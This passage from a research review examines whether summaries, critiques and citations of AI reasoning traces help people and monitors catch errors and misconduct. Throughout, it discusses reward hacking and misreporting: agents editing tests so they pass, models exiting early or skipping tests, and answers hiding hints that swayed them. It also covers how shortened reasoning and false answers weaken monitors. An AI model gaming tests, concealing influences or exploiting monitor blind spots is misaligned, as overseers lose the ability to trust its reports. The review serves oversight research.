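People who found a summary helpful accepted 71% of the wrong answers, compared with 18% for those who didn't. But finding a summary helpful was almost useless as a sign that the answer was right. When people found the summary helpful, 52% of the answers were right, compared with 47% when they didn't.

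The same pattern appears with raw traces, so summarizing doesn't cause it. It disappears with the two-sided explanation, perhaps because someone can find an objection helpful and reject the answer because of it. Some of the pattern may also arise because participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and those who had just accepted it may have been inclined to approve of the reasoning behind it.

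Confidence doesn't seem to be a better guide. Palod and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of each judgment but don't compare the formats on this. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the step-by-step format was rated highest for ease and for how far people would rely on it, and it was also the best for locating errors. But the series of smaller questions was rated second-lowest for ease and had the second-highest rate of locating errors. A format can be good for finding errors whether people rate it high or low for ease, so an overseer has to measure accuracy directly.

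Summary readers made about as many correct judgments as trace readers and had far less to read, so these results don't show that people should read raw traces instead. At the average length that *TRACE* reports for DeepSeek-R1, eight raw traces would take more than an hour to read, while Palod and colleagues expected the whole session to last about 20 minutes. If their traces were anywhere near that length, the people in the trace group must have skimmed. In that case, the study compares a full reading of a summary with a hurried look at the trace, which is the choice most overseers face, but it can't show how well people would do with the trace and plenty of time.

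### How far the results apply to overseers

Palod and colleagues chose participants who couldn't check the answers themselves, whereas professional overseers would usually know the subject. For example, a programmer who reads "changed the expected value so that it passes" doesn't need to be told what is wrong with it.

Expertise may protect people from over-relying on AI less than one would hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label, the tutors' over-reliance rate was 66% and the workers' was 76%. When the AI also gave written reasons, the rates were 75% and 80%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But a nonsignificant difference in a small study doesn't show that the tutors had lost their advantage. Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance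 (p = .004).

The tasks were also much shorter than an agent's work. Someone checking a four-step solution doesn't have to connect a password that appears early with a login fifteen thousand tokens later. Participants were looking for wrong answers or flawed arguments, whereas an overseer also looks for unauthorized actions, which may be easier to recognize. An agent that pays a stranger $5,000 is more alarming than a wrong sign in an integral, so the acceptance rates for wrong answers may overstate how often overseers would miss blatant misconduct.

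These results may be too optimistic for a model that is trying to deceive. R1's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and in the other experiments researchers planted the errors. The one-sided explanation came closest to deception, since its author was told to defend the answer whether or not it was right. The author was not told to hide anything, and readers still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. A model that knew where the weak point was and wanted to draw attention away from it could presumably do more harm.

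Working conditions also affect how well people find errors. None of the three main experiments imposed a time limit or required anyone to review hundreds of summaries in a day. Half the answers in the study by Palod and colleagues were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. At the billing company, agents edited tests in only 31 of 4,000 sessions, and a reviewer who has approved a hundred summaries in a row may not be very suspicious of the next one.

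The experiments tested only one kind of summary. Both teams told GPT-4o-mini to highlight "key events and outcomes", which didn't call for special attention to doubts, failed attempts or skipped checks. No participant read a summary written to expose problems. The two-sided explanation included objections, but it was written without access to the trace, so they were guesses about what might have gone wrong. For the integral, they included several mistakes that R1 hadn't made. Participants also couldn't move back and forth between a summary and the passages behind it, as interactive tools such as *ReTrace* might allow.

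A more useful experiment would give professional reviewers ten minutes with either the raw trace of an agent's work or a summary written for overseers. Some of the agents would have cheated, and reviewers would say whether anything was wrong and at which step. To reliably distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 40% one, each group would have to review about 385 sessions that contained a problem, nearly four times the number of wrong answers each group judged in the study by Palod and colleagues. Reviewing those sessions would take each group about 64 hours, plus the time for sessions in which nothing went wrong.

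## What automated monitors miss when reasoning is shortened

People read summaries mainly because they don't have 94 minutes to read a full trace. An automated monitor can process the whole trace at once, so saving time is a much weaker reason to give it a summary. The summarizer also has to read the full trace before shortening it. If it finds a line such as "I'll change the expected value so that it passes", it could flag the problem itself.

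Cost can still be a reason to shorten reasoning. The billing company's 4,000 weekly sessions total 120 million tokens. If a good monitor costs, say, $10 per million tokens, reading everything costs $1,200 a week. The company could have a model at a tenth of the price condense each trace to 400 tokens and give the good monitor only the summaries. That would cut the bill by almost 90%, but the good monitor could then judge only what the cheaper model had kept.

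Long text can also distract a monitor. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), verbose reasoning makes weak models worse at oversight, so a weak monitor may do better with well-chosen extracts than with the full text. A customer's monitor often has to work from a summary because the provider supplies nothing else.

A monitor has less reasoning to read when it sees only the agent's actions and answers, when it sees a summary, or when it sees the complete trace of a model trained to reason briefly. Most of the measurements below concern monitors with no reasoning to read or models trained for brevity, so they don't directly test summaries.

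### Monitors that see only the actions

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored an OpenAI reasoning model during its training (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it had discovered two ways to cheat: ending the program before all the tests had run, or raising an exception that made the testing software skip them. One monitor read the model's tool calls and final outputs. Another, the same GPT-4o model with the same prompt, also read the chain of thought.

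| Method of cheating | Caught from actions and outputs | Caught with the chain of thought as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both methods together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor missed 40% of the cheating without the chain of thought and only 5% with it. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was similar in both cases, at 81% without the chain of thought and 77% with it, so it didn't catch more cheating just by flagging everything. The precision figures are rough, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating while the researchers could confirm only these two kinds.

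Once Baker and colleagues knew about the two tricks, they could find them with a simple text search, so the evidence wasn't hidden. The monitor needed the reasoning because the model had written its intention there in plain words, which made the information easier to use.

Another of their experiments resembles the billing case. They told agents not to edit the tests but left them able to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's changes to the tests. A monitor that read only the chain of thought eventually caught nearly all the cheating, because the agents wrote about it more openly as training went on.

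OpenAI's later evaluations were much broader, with 24 test environments. Some add a hint to a prompt and test whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify the method a model used to solve a problem, or predict a property of the model's output, such as cheating.

These evaluations score monitors with g-mean², which rewards both catching real cases and leaving innocent ones alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. Hints complicate the scoring, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same score in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* and explain how it accounts for this.

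Suppose a model chooses C 10% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with a hint that points to C. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of those 50 percentage points, or 80% of the C answers. If the monitor flags 60% of the C answers, its true positive rate is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The score is

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

Here TPR is the true positive rate. TNR₀ is the share of no-hint responses that the monitor correctly passes, and TNR₁ is the same share for responses in which the model saw the hint but chose a different answer. If TNR₀ is 0.95 and TNR₁ is 0.90, the score is about 0.69.

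On this measure, monitors did better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought. They also gained more from extra computing time. If someone hides the reasoning from a monitor to save money, giving it more time to examine the actions may therefore not make up for the loss.

OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but it compared models that had reasoned more with models that had reasoned less, not full traces with shortened ones. The finding therefore doesn't show that cutting a long trace in half makes it half as useful. Length is also an unreliable guide to monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer text during training may hold back gains in monitorability, and that reasoning about harder tasks, which often takes more words, was consistently harder to monitor.

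OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". This made the models easier to monitor, but the improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the reply and not the new chain of thought. The billing company can ask its agent whether it edited any tests, but it will see only the reply, which is less informative than the chain of thought.

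### What the final answer leaves out

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared models' reasoning with their answers. He gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with six kinds of misleading hints. One kind gave a professor's opinion, and another was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

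| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

In 55.4% of all these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, so a monitor that read only the answer would have missed it. Among the 9,222 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time.

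In the bottom row, the reasoning contains no mention of the hint, so even a perfect summary would leave it out. This limits what better summaries could achieve here.

Qwen3.5-27B left the hint out of its answer in 20% of cases, Step-3.5-Flash in 95%, and gpt-oss-120b in all 819 of its answers. Often this was because the answer was just a single letter. An overseer who receives only "C" can at least see that the explanation is missing.

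Other answers were more misleading. One question asked about the effects of diabetes, and the hint pointed to an answer about catheters that contradicts standard medical knowledge. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an argument for the right option, but its answer supported the hinted one with a theory about diluted urine that Young says never appeared in the reasoning. Someone reading only the answer would have seen a fluent medical argument and no sign of the hint.

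Models also mentioned some hints more often than others. The answer omitted a hint found in the reasoning in 39% of cases involving a professor's opinion and 63% of those involving the stolen answer key, even though an overseer would much rather know about the theft.

Keyword search is a crude method that can miss real acknowledgments of a hint and count false ones. Young points out that it misses paraphrases. Some of his keywords, such as "source" and "consistent", are also common words that could appear by chance, which is far more likely in several thousand tokens of reasoning than in a one-letter answer. The search also counts a trace such as "the professor thinks C, but I should work it out myself" as an acknowledgment, although nothing in it indicates that the hint decided the answer.

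Young's definition of an influenced case is loose as well. It includes every wrong answer that matched the hint, even if the model would have made the same mistake without it, so some of the 11.8% may be ordinary errors. Unlike OpenAI's score, Young's percentages don't account for such coincidences.

### Why an answer is only a rough stand-in for a summary

The 63% may be a poor estimate of how often a summary would leave out the hint. The model writes its answer for a user who asked which option was right, so a single letter can be enough. A separate summarizer has to describe the finished trace, which takes more than a single letter, and it might keep the hint far more often than 37% of the time.

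A summary could also reveal less than the model's answer. A model that intends to explain its choice may well mention the professor, while a summarizer with 100 words for a long trace may omit the professor as a minor detail. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* places summaries between the raw trace and the explanation that a user sees, and warns that each step away from the trace can lose information. If so, summaries may generally be more informative than answers, but the paper doesn't test this.

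The omissions may also follow a different pattern. Young suggests that training models on the correctness of their answers teaches them to present clean answers without mentioning hints or doubts. He offers this as a hypothesis. If he is right, the answer will tend to omit what looks bad. An independent summarizer has had no such training on this model's behalf, so it should be more likely to omit what looks dull. (A provider might of course instruct its summarizer to remove certain things for other reasons.)

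A record of actions is an even poorer stand-in for a summary, because it contains things a summary doesn't. The billing company's log shows the exact change the agent made to the test. A monitor that has both the log and a summary can catch an edit the summary omits, and use the summary to work out why the agent made it. A retention rate measured for summaries alone would underestimate such a monitor's performance.

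### Training a model to reason briefly

Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers have an incentive to train models to use fewer of them. The monitor then receives a short text, as it would with a summary. A summary leaves the original trace intact, so someone with access can check whether it mentions that the model edited a test. But if training has taught the model not to write about such an edit, there is no fuller trace to check.

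Training can also change how the model does the task. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a write-up of a short research project, the small model Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one. At first it checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training that rewarded short correct answers, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its failures, it had checked paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes. Its reasoning was shorter because it had checked less carefully, and a monitor reading that reasoning would have seen an accurate record of what it did.

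Shortening reasoning can also help monitors. A model retrained to reason more briefly writes a new trace, which could be both shorter and more revealing than the old one, whereas a summary can't contain more evidence of misbehavior than the trace it came from.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three ways to encourage brevity. One cut off any response that exceeded a fixed length during training. Another put a target length in the prompt and penalized the model for missing it. The last rewarded correct responses for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. A monitor then read the chain of thought and judged whether a planted cue had changed the model's answer.

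Shortening the reasoning did little harm to monitoring when the cue was the user's opinion. In one example, a user asks whether tax credits for clean energy are sound policy, and other material reveals the user's politics. Some models' reasoning became up to 70% shorter, but no model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08. Even the shortest traces began by describing the user, with remarks like "Since Greg is left leaning".

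The other cues were sentences added to medical questions, claiming that most colleagues or most doctors favored a particular wrong answer. Here too, the scores of most of the trained models fell by 0.1 or less. But with a target of 512 tokens, the lowest in the study, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

In one of these questions, a patient develops a fever and rigid muscles after surgery and needs the drug dantrolene. The cue is a claim that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine both before and after training. Before training, it cited the cue as its reason, but after training with the 512-token target, it gave only a clinical argument and didn't mention the cue.

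When Qwen3-8B followed the cue, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored it in 6% of responses before training and 40% after. The cue still influenced answers after training, when a claim about colleagues raised the probability of the wrong answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 33 before.

Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but changed its role. In one trace it wrote, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect," as if the colleagues had agreed with a conclusion the model reached on its own. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A search for the word "colleagues" would count them as acknowledgments, but they gave the monitor no evidence that the colleagues had decided the answer.

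An overseer can't judge this risk from the length of a trace alone. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B after training with the fixed cutoff, yet it scored 0.49 to Qwen3-8B's 0.83. The loss depended more on how much the reasoning had been shortened than on its final length. To measure that reduction, an overseer would need traces from the model before its training, which usually only the developer has.

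### Shorter reasoning and faithfulness

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness by testing whether a model's reasoning on one question helps another model predict its answer to a similar question. For the original Qwen3-8B, the other model predicted correctly 68.3% of the time without the reasoning and 77.8% with it. The reasoning therefore raised accuracy by 9.5 of a possible 31.7 points, a score of 30%.

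This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method. The main cause was that the models had become less consistent, not that their reasoning left out information. They gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation can make such answers predictable.

For example, when predicting diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B almost always based its answer on the patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a 1,000-token target, its reasoning still put glucose first, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. It predicted diabetes for a quarter of the patients with normal glucose. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 77% to 12%, but someone reading only the traces might not have noticed any change. Summarizing the reasoning cannot cause this mismatch, because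 the model has already answered by then.

*side effects of length penalty in rl* reports the opposite result for faithfulness on a different test. When a hint made a model switch its answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason to switch. This happened more often the more the training had shortened the reasoning. Shorter responses were more faithful to begin with, but this explained less than half of the improvement in the most strongly trained model. The researchers couldn't explain the rest.

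An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found that similar training reduced faithfulness. It counted reasoning as faithful if it contained words such as "Stanford" or "professor". When the later researchers counted mentions the same way, they largely reproduced its numbers. When they counted only cases where the answer depended on the hint, faithfulness increased instead. A model with a limited number of tokens might well leave out the hint that a professor prefers C when it doesn't affect the answer, but still mention it when it does.

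The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found serious losses in monitorability only with the heaviest compression, and *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that the reasoning couldn't be shortened beyond a certain point without ruining the model's abilities. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that disagree. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, though models learned to cheat by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty above a fixed length did reduce monitorability in toy tasks.

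Moderate pressure to be brief therefore seems fairly safe when monitors are looking for known influences on an answer, but the evidence comes from small models and short questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test long agent tasks with hidden objectives, but even models several times larger than theirs couldn't complete them reliably. It is easier for an agent to mention one professor in 500 tokens than to account for forty skipped checks.

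### Checking the conclusion instead of the reasoning

A summary usually keeps the conclusion even if it drops most of the steps. In the invoice example, the summary gave the agent's total but none of the additions. A monitor could compare the total with the bank statement, but this would check only the answer, not the reasoning.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the right answer helps monitors find mistakes in reasoning. They collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and identified the first false step in each flawed solution. They then had eight models check the solutions as monitors, with and without the right answer. One monitor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked its own solutions as well as those from the other two models.

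| Average over eight monitors | Without the right answer | With the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions flagged | 62% | 84% |
| Sound solutions passed | 66% | 76% |
| First false step correctly identified | 26% | 38% |

When the monitors were given the right answer, nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from physics solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. Another 24 solutions reached the right answer despite a false step, and for these the detection rate fell by 8 points, with an interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. A program that only compared final answers would have done better overall than the average monitor, but it would have missed the false step in all 24.

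Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors a wrong answer and told them it was known to be correct. When this false answer matched the conclusion of a flawed solution, monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had none. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without help. In 98 of those cases, the same monitor passed the solution when given the false answer.

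Conversely, when the false answer contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new alarms, the monitor flagged a step in the middle of the solution, though the steps were correct. The monitor may have started by concluding that the solution was wrong and then looked for a faulty step, so an alarm about step 7 may mislead a reviewer into thinking that the monitor found an error there.

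More capable monitors had the same weakness. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best of the eight monitors when they weren't given the right answer, but its rate of flagging flawed solutions fell from 83% to 19% when it was given a false answer that matched the solution's conclusion.

In the billing case, the tests pass because the agent edited one of them. The statement "all tests pass" could mislead a monitor in the same way, because it looks like independent confirmation that the agent's code is right. The monitor may then read the rest of the summary less critically.

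Correct answers with faulty reasoning are not rare. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on artificial grade-school mathematics produced invalid reasoning for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. For the physics questions, the figure was 16% (24 of 154). Most of the errors there were harmless because they were in side remarks or in approaches the model had abandoned or corrected. Only two undermined the argument for the answer.

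The physics solutions were numbered lists, typically of ten to twelve steps, that the models wrote on request. They resemble a thorough summary more than a raw chain of thought. The average monitor identified the first false step only about a quarter of the time when it saw the whole solution, and it did slightly worse when it saw the steps one at a time. These low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task. When human experts and a pair of AI models both named a false step, they agreed on which one only 51% of the time.

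### Giving one monitor the trace and its summary

The most direct way to measure what a monitor loses by reading a summary is to compare its performance with the summary to its performance with the full trace. *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (Algaba and colleagues, 2026), as described by Yeadon and colleagues, examined how much full traces and summaries each help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether it could see the original prompt.

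Predicting correctness is a limited test of oversight. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a reader can do fairly well by guessing from the difficulty of the question, without finding any error. An agent that edits a test may also still produce code that works.

An experiment for overseers could use agents like those in Baker and colleagues' study, which could edit their own tests. Undoing the edits would show which agents had cheated. The researchers would collect 400 runs with cheating and 400 without, then give the same monitor each run's reasoning in several forms:

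- the raw trace;
- a summary written with a general prompt, like those that providers offer;
- a summary written with a prompt that asks for doubts, failed attempts and rule-breaking;
- randomly chosen passages from the trace, with the same total length as the summary.

The random passages would show whether summarizing works better than just giving the monitor less to read. The monitor should also judge each run from the actions alone and from the actions with each version of the reasoning, since a customer's monitor would normally have the log.

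This experiment would be easier to run with monitors than with people. People who had read the raw trace would remember it when they read the summary, so each version would need its own group of readers. With a monitor, a fresh copy can judge each version, so the two verdicts on every run can be compared directly. If they differed for a quarter of the 400 runs with cheating, the difference in catch rates would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

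For each run, the researchers should record whether the monitor flagged it, whether it identified the right passage, and whether the summary had kept that passage. They should also set the monitor to the same false-alarm rate for every version of the reasoning, because a monitor that flags runs more readily will catch more real problems and raise more false alarms.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of cheating when it reads raw traces and 70% when it reads summaries, and the summaries keep the passage that reveals the cheating 80% of the time. If the monitor never catches cheating that the summary omits, it catches 87.5% of the cheating that the summary includes. Of the 25 percentage points lost, 19 would then come from omissions and six from rewording, such as turning "changed the expected value so that it passes" into "updated the test suite". Better instructions to the summarizer might recover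 some of the 19 points, and quoting the passage word for word might recover the other six.

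## Summaries that lead back to the original text

A summary that quotes the line "I'll change the expected value so that it passes" can't lose the meaning through rewording. Quotations are also easy to check, because a program can search the trace for the exact words and reject the summary if it doesn't find them.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. The agent may have retracted the statement in the next sentence, or what it calls a "sandbox" may be the live database. The summarizer also chooses which lines to quote, and only someone with the trace can search it for the quotation. A provider could do this for its customers, but a provider that hides traces to keep competitors from learning from them also has a reason not to quote them at length.

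### Citing the source passage

A citation lets the reader see the context that a short quotation lacks. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) used GPT-4 to summarize doctors' notes for patients, split each summary into small claims, and match each claim to a passage in the note. When a reader points at a claim, the program highlights the matching passage.

Twenty people answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 mistakes. To answer correctly, they had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed. With the links, they got 70% right and took 1.8 minutes per question on average, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without the links. Their confidence didn't differ significantly with or without the links, so people who had missed the mistakes felt about as sure as people who had found them.

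Medical experts checked 159 of the links and found 129 fully correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make an unsupported claim look well founded.

Their program can also show omissions. When the reader holds down a key, it highlights every passage of the note that the summary covers, so the unhighlighted text is what the summary left out. This is practical for a 300-word note with a 150-word summary. But if a 300-word summary of a 22,500-word trace covered 1,500 words of it, the reader would have 21,000 unhighlighted words to look through, which would take 88 minutes.

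Highlighting can also make readers less careful. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a model highlights the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer. With highlights, they took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 when the same answers had none. They recognized more of the right answers (84% vs. 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% vs. 72%).

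The two experiments probably had different results because they involved different kinds of mistakes. In the medical notes, the summary disagreed with its source, and a link let the reader compare the two passages. A model solving a problem may use the right facts and then miscalculate, so the highlights look reassuring even though the answer is wrong. Similarly, in the billing case, a citation could confirm that the agent wrote "all tests pass" without revealing that it had edited one of them.

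*HoT* argues that highlights should still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. Its figures support this when more than about 75% of the answers are right. But even then, readers accept 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without them, which is a bad trade for an overseer.

Software can do some of the checking. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) presents a method for agents that continue long tasks from summaries of their own earlier work. The method splits each summary into entries, retrieves the relevant part of the original record, and deletes any entry that a judging model finds unsupported. Such entries can cause failures. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry. But deleting unsupported entries can't restore a fact that the summarizer left out.

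### Asking for the errors

Besides asking specific questions, an overseer can tell the summarizer to look for errors. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) used a prompt that limited summaries of conversations between people and AI agents to 250 characters. If the agent's last message contains errors, the summarizer must "give these errors more weight". Without this instruction, a summary that short might leave an error out.

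A summarizer given a clear question can still leave out part of the answer. *ReSUM* (2026) uses several cooperating models to write summaries that answer a particular question, and lists incomplete coverage and missing keywords among the models' errors. In one case, a planning model misidentified what to look for, so the next model retrieved the wrong material and the summary was incomplete. Another model detected the omission, and a second attempt fixed it.

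Anthropic gave its summarizer a list of harms and told it to report clearly harmful behavior that wasn't on the list, so that it would also catch problems nobody had thought to ask about.

### How Anthropic summarized computer use

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company worried about familiar abuses, such as spam, and about ones it hadn't thought of. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company looked for both. The method resembles the summary tree for books but has only two levels.

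At the first level, a model summarizes one interaction, meaning everything Claude received and everything it produced in response. An interaction can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary is a few hundred tokens long. The summary follows a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any effects in the real world, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt secret to make the summarizer harder to attack.

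At the second level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, and writes a usage summary that describes the different things the user did, analyzes possible harms, and cites representative interactions that a person can open. The prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns a tier to help Anthropic decide which cases people should review.

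The method works best on harms that no single interaction reveals. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately might give every click a low score, and five hundred low scores look like harmless use. A model that reads five hundred summaries, each about clicking on an advertisement, can recognize the click farm.

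Almost any summary will mention the click, because it is the main event of its interaction. A skipped check is a minor detail in a long trace, so a tree of summaries would probably lose the forty skipped checks in the earlier example. Summaries of summaries should therefore be good for finding patterns in main events but not in details.

The instruction to look beyond the list of harms also worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. Excluding known testers, the worst user behavior that Sumers and colleagues report was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

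Anthropic built this system to catch people misusing Claude, not to catch Claude making mistakes or cheating. The summaries covered requests and responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote them, was not a reasoning model. An overseer could apply the same two levels to reasoning traces, but the accuracy might differ.

### What 98% complete leaves open

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from employees testing the system. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale. A rating of at least "mostly" accurate or "mostly" complete, meaning only minor deficiencies, was good enough for judging harm. 96% of the summaries met this standard for accuracy and 98% met it for completeness.

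This is a better check than most summarizers get, because the raters had the originals. But harmful interactions are rare, so they barely affect an average. If 20 of 10,000 interactions were harmful and the summaries omitted the harm in ten of them, overall completeness would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the summaries would omit the harm in half of the interactions the overseer was looking for.

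A score of 98% leaves 200 seriously incomplete summaries in 10,000. Anywhere from none to all of the 20 harmful interactions could be among them. The summarizer is told to report harms, which should raise the retention rate for harmful interactions, but people who misuse Claude may disguise what they are doing, which would lower it. Sumers and colleagues could have narrowed this range by reporting the results of the employees' tests separately, since many of those presumably involved deliberate misuse. They also don't give the sample size.

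Reviewers of usage summaries read the summary first and, if they agreed that it suggested a violation, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". This finding is good evidence about alarming summaries, but reviewers had no reason to open the originals behind a summary that looked harmless.

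The same problem affects their measurements of precision and recall, where recall is the share of real cases that a system catches. They compared the model's harm tiers with the judgments that reviewers reached through this process. Suppose 100 users are misusing Claude and the usage summaries reveal it for 60 of them. Reviewers open the originals for those 60 and confirm the misuse, but the other 40 count as innocent because nobody looked at what they had done. If the model put 57 of the 60 in a harmful tier, its measured recall is 95%, but its true recall is 57%.

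The omissions might have been much less common than this. The check on first-level summaries didn't depend on whether a summary looked alarming, so it would have caught some omissions there. Anthropic also ran separate classifiers on the prompts. But a high recall figure from this procedure would not show that omissions were rare.

Reviewers could check a random sample of the originals whose summaries look harmless. If 20 of 10,000 interactions are harmful and the summaries omit the harm in half of those, reviewers would have to open about a thousand originals to find each missed case.

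Reading the flagged cases in full takes much less time. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of AI sends researchers about 50 records of agents' work a week for manual review, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the company's August 2026 risk report. If each record took 94 minutes to read, all 50 would take 78 hours, or about a working week for two people.

### Layers that a reader can open

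Another approach is to let readers expand a summary into the original text. *ReTrace* does this for reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. A second model divides the trace into phases, such as defining the problem or checking the solution, and writes a short summary of each phase and each of its parts. The reader can open a phase to see the summaries of its parts, then open a part to read DeepSeek-R1's exact words. The program can show the phases as blocks or along a timeline.

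Eighteen people used the raw trace, the blocks and the timeline, each with a different problem.

| Result | Raw trace | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of their description of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median error in estimating how much of the reasoning was checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
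| Judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Median ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

People understood the reasoning better with the layers and found the task easier. The huge improvement in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the program displays each phase's share on the screen. People were no better at judging answers, but almost everyone judged them correctly anyway, since the problems were as easy as adding 48 and 24. No task required them to find a planted error. The layers did not save a significant amount of time.

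Layered summaries also depend on readers opening the detail. In an earlier trial, all four experts started from the overview and opened only some of the detail. One said that after looking at the summaries, "I would just not click the other small boxes". This is a sensible way to use the program, but readers could miss a line about editing a test if it is in a box they don't open.

Software also has trouble deciding when to open the original. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that stores summaries in a layer above the raw records. For each question, a router decides whether to answer from the summaries or go to the records. The summaries alone led to a wrong answer on 431 questions. The router still relied on the summaries for 191 of these, and in about 148 of those 191 cases the summaries didn't contain the evidence needed to answer.

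### Critiques in place of summaries

An overseer who wants to find errors could ask for a critique instead of a summary. A critique lists possible flaws in the trace, such as "At step 212 the agent changed the expected value of a failing test", so the reviewer knows what may be wrong and where to check. It can leave out the parts that went well.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier research in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people critiqued a model's critiques. On a set of Chinese college-entrance mathematics questions, a small model's answers were right 46% of the time. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued its critiques were right 56% of the time, which still left them wrong on nearly half the questions.

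Critiques can narrow what reviewers look at. In a tiny trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish much, but if a shared critique does make reviewers' judgments more alike, a second reviewer adds less protection than one would expect, because both might miss whatever the critique missed.

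Readers may also think that unflagged text has no problems. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) tested a tool that highlights fallacies in online text, and one participant worried that people would assume the rest of the text was fine.

ReasonDiag, the error-checking program from *When the Chain Breaks*, puts flags of this kind on a map of the trace. It divides the trace into sentences, picks out the claims it can check, and identifies the earlier claims each one depends on. It checks facts by searching the web, and checks logic by translating the claims into formulas and using a solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Flagged steps appear in red, with lines to the later steps they affect.

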